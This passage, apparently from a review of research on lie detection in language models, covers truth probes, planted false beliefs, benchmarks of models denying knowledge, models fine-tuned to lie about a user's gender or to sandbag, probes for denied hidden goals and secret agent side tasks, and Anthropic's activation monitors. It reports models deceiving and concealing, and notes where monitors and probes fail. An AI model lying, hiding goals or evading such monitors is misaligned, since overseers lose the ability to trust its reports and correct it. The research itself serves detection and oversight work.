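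The prompted model used the false claims in its work, but it often abandoned them when challenged, and its representations of them differed from those of genuine knowledge. The model trained on documents usually kept the claims, even when told that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. Its representations of them were often similar to those of genuine knowledge. But claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, were easier to dislodge, and their representations remained distinguishable from those of genuine knowledge.

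The probe readings broadly agreed with the model's behaviour, including where planting a belief only partly worked. This is some of the best evidence that a truth probe can follow what a model believes when the belief is false. Familiarity could also explain the readings, since training on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F makes the claim familiar to the model as well as credible. The false gravity claim had just as many training documents but gave different readings, so recent exposure can't be the only factor. But the model's earlier training had included far more text about the real law of gravity, so a measure of overall familiarity might show the same pattern.

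Even training a model on a claim may not give it a definite belief. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it, so it isn't clear what a correct probe should return for that model.

A follow-up study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to accept whatever appeared in a marked block of facts at the start of the prompt. The training worked better than prompting the original model, but the models gave up these beliefs under repeated challenge more easily than beliefs planted by training on documents about one fact.

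### Denying knowledge

Planted facts give a model false beliefs that it states sincerely, so tests for lying need statements that the model believes to be false. Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. Under its definition, as given in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

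In the hardest of the seven datasets, the model sees a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, and must say whether it knows the answer. If it says no, but has consistently picked the right option elsewhere, the benchmark counts the denial as a lie. This label may be wrong, because a model could reliably pick the best of four options and still be unsure of the answer.

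One of the benchmark's own probes was trained on pairs of identical statements made under honest and deceptive instructions. It had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. A score this low means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The wording of the answers probably explains most of this. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers are. Imagine a detector that reads no activations and flags every denial. If $a$ is the share of lies that are denials and $b$ the share of honest answers that are, then

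$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac12(1 + a - b) = \tfrac12(1 + 0.899 - 0.068) \approx 0.916$$

A detector that instead treated denials as especially honest would score 0.084, not far from 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way on a middle layer, and it scored 0.936, not far from 0.916. A probe could therefore look excellent or terrible on this dataset depending on whether "I do not know" falls on the deceptive or the honest side of its direction. Even the probe that scored 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

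Changing the type of probe doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried six types at two depths in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, including a non-linear probe and one built to separate truth from negation. Eleven of the twelve results on this dataset were between 0.12 and 0.19, and the other was 0.42. Probes trained on half of this dataset reached about 0.95 on the other half. The information needed to separate the two classes was therefore present, but here too, much of it may have come from the wording.

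### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by keeping only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Any detector that relies on the words of the answer should do no better than chance on these.

Al Zami and colleagues first tested directions built from role-play. A model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the direction is the difference of means between the two groups. This method needs no labelled lies, so the direction can't pick up the quirks of a particular set of lies. Earlier deceptive characters had misled people by controlling what they disclosed, so the researchers added four who know an answer and claim not to, along with honest characters who really don't know, or who know and say so.

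A direction built from the new roles alone detected the phrase "I don't know" rather than lies. It flagged 88% of Llama's lies on the full dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

They computed a second direction, again as a difference of means, from 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, which ask about unrecorded details of real places. After every question they inserted the same two denials of knowing the answer. These denials are false after the questions the model can answer and true after the others, so the answerable questions supply the "lie" end of the direction.

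The table gives the AUROC of both kinds of direction when lies and honest denials share their wording. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed. It is well above 0.5 for some models, presumably because the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and a random direction can partly reflect that difference.

| Model | Known against unknowable | Best role-play direction | Upper limit for random directions |
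|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat random directions clearly on Mistral, less securely on Llama (the lower bound of its 95% interval is 0.728) and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies and the answers shared only their opening sentence. Role-play directions did no better than good random ones on Llama and Qwen, but one of them passed the test on Mistral.

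A knowledge direction is closer to a belief direction than a general "deception" direction would be, because it is supposed to detect what the model knows regardless of what it says. The evidence that it does so is limited. The known and unknowable questions differ in topic, and a classifier that saw only the text could tell the training questions apart 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues got nearly the same direction from a second set of matched questions, but a classifier could still separate those 86% of the time. An ordinary probe at the same layer also did about as well as the knowledge direction on Llama (0.779), so the result doesn't depend on contrasting known with unknowable questions.

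They also steered Llama with a role-play direction in 27 scenarios that gave it a reason to hide a fact. Adding the direction lowered its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. However, the steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have lowered disclosure by changing the role the model was playing.

### Whether trained liars believe otherwise

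Several of the models in these tests were fine-tuned to lie. In the best-known example, Gender Secret, a model learns to treat the user as male or female and to deny knowing which. The denial is a lie only if the model believes it knows the user's gender. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for evidence of such beliefs in seven families of open-weight models trained to deceive, and found little.

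Fine-tuning a model to claim that the sky is green could have three results, all with the same output. The model might still believe that the sky is blue and lie about it, it might come to believe that the sky is green, or it might learn to produce "green" after "sky" as a reflex, without anything like a belief about the colour. The developers of one family of models, trained to underperform on purpose, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

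This makes results on models trained to lie difficult to interpret, because a probe can score poorly even if it reads belief correctly, and can score well without reading belief at all. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 denials as lies, but the model believes 40 of them. A perfect lie detector flags only the other 60, so its measured recall is 60%. A detector that responds to the phrase "I don't know" flags all 100, so its measured recall is 100%.

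Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer. They used a system prompt to produce the behaviour, kept only the responses whose reasoning showed the relevant belief, and fine-tuned the model on those responses without the prompt. The trained models discuss their secret openly in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. One writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

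The researchers had also trained the reasoning, so it could be as much of a reflex as the answer. They therefore gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. In one, the user wants "I was very pleased with the trip" translated into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen models acted on the planted gender in 78% of such cases and the older ones in 60%. The Liars' Bench model trained to treat the user as male did so in 49% of cases, and an earlier model trained to treat the user as female assumed a man in 23%. These tasks apply Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standard of use to the model's behaviour instead of to a direction.

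The researchers compared three detectors on ordinary models told to lie and on the new models trained to lie. Like the Liars' Bench probe, the Apollo probe uses honest and deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector uses the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, rather than its activations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

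| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is almost at chance, but its AUROC is 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. Much of its failure therefore seems to come from a threshold set on ordinary text, as with the logic problems that a small model always answered YES. An AUROC of 0.75 is still too low to rely on.

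Fine-tuning wasn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues produced the Gender Secret behaviour with a system prompt instead, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did badly, so they don't transfer well to that kind of lie. But the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal it depends on.

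A language model judge that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed, and it may leave out the lies that matter most.

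The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no belief in a hidden goal. They think detectors could still be useful as one of several tools in an audit, where a signal that only correlates with lying may be enough. When they tested 31 models on lies told under instruction, all their detectors worked better on more capable models. Nobody has shown that this trend holds for lies that models learn in training.

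Published scores for these detectors can also depend on small details. In the original Apollo result, the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### Training on more kinds of falsehood

Most of these probes were trained on a few hundred or a few thousand simple examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to see whether a larger and more varied dataset would help. The transcripts include games of deception, pressure to lie and false reports of what a tool had returned.

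Nearly all of the falsehoods are what Hollinsworth and colleagues call contextual, meaning that they contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant says it passed, anyone can label the statement without knowing which model wrote it. Other falsehoods are introspective, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, and labeling these requires knowing about the particular model. The researchers trained probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, because introspective ones are scarce and hard to verify, and then tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

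In the clearest test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models both deny having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained one model to have that goal and the other to have a different one, so the denial is a lie from the first and honest from the second. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and, at a threshold chosen on other data, caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

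This result is stronger evidence than a high score on Liars' Bench, because neither wording nor topic can explain it. The probe also could not have learned which model had which goal, because it was trained on contextual falsehoods. But the activations might differ because the first model recognises a goal it was trained on, whether or not it denies having that goal. One control is to have the same model admit the goal. A probe for lies should then give a low score, and a probe for recognition should not. Hollinsworth and colleagues often score an answer by the difference between the probe's readings after "Yes" and after "No", which would cancel a signal that is equally strong after both.

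Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a statement if it has learned training data that it could predict well only by taking the statement as true. This criterion is also open to Cooney and colleagues' objection, since in practice it is hard to show that the model could not have learned the data another way, such as through a reflex.

The successful probe is a small transformer rather than a single direction. It combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last exchange. Its success shows that a pattern learned from one kind of falsehood can apply to another but, as with the attention probe for DeepSeek-R1, it doesn't show that a single direction would have been enough.

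The researchers also tested their probes on software agents that had been given a secret side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the probes identified the steps that served the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model given only the agent's actions. The improvement is small, but running a probe takes far less compute than using a second large model to read everything.

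### One probe or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from similar failures. They argue that there are several kinds of deception, and that developers should choose a probe for the kind they are worried about.

Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on Gemma 2 9B with a method like that of the Apollo probe. The model receives a system prompt telling it to be honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual sentence. The probe is trained to distinguish the two prompts from the model's activations on the sentence, leaving out the last five tokens so that the sentence has not yet become true or false. Across 2,000 probes that varied in prompts, sentences, layer and tokens, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the sentences 2.5%.

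Researchers wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe trained with the usual general prompt had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they selected on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from using a probe for dishonesty under pressure on questions where the model knows the facts but is under pressure to misstate them.

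The score of 0.797 is an upper limit because the researchers chose each specialised probe by its score on the same dataset they used to report the result. With 23 prompts to choose from, some would produce a probe that beat the general one by luck. Experiments on artificial data suggest that specialised probes can achieve much of the gain when the kind of deception is known beforehand, but someone monitoring a deployed model may not know what kind to expect.

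If each kind of deception needs its own direction, deception probes fail the standard of uniformity. That alone would not be evidence against a single direction for belief, because these probes learn to recognise an instruction to deceive, and a model might represent bluffing and concealment differently but represent the facts it is hiding the same way in both cases. The results also don't conflict with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, because a flexible probe trained on 28 kinds of data can combine many directions, unlike a single linear probe.

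### Internal monitors at Anthropic

The most successful detector in the tests by Cooney and colleagues relied on the model's written reasoning, which may be becoming a worse source of evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy monitors that read activations.

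The team's newer tools do not depend on finding a truth direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

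Such a description can give both the proposition and the model's attitude towards it, so it is closer to Chalmers's thought log than a truth direction is. But training rewards a description only for letting the second model rebuild the activation, and never directly for being accurate. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
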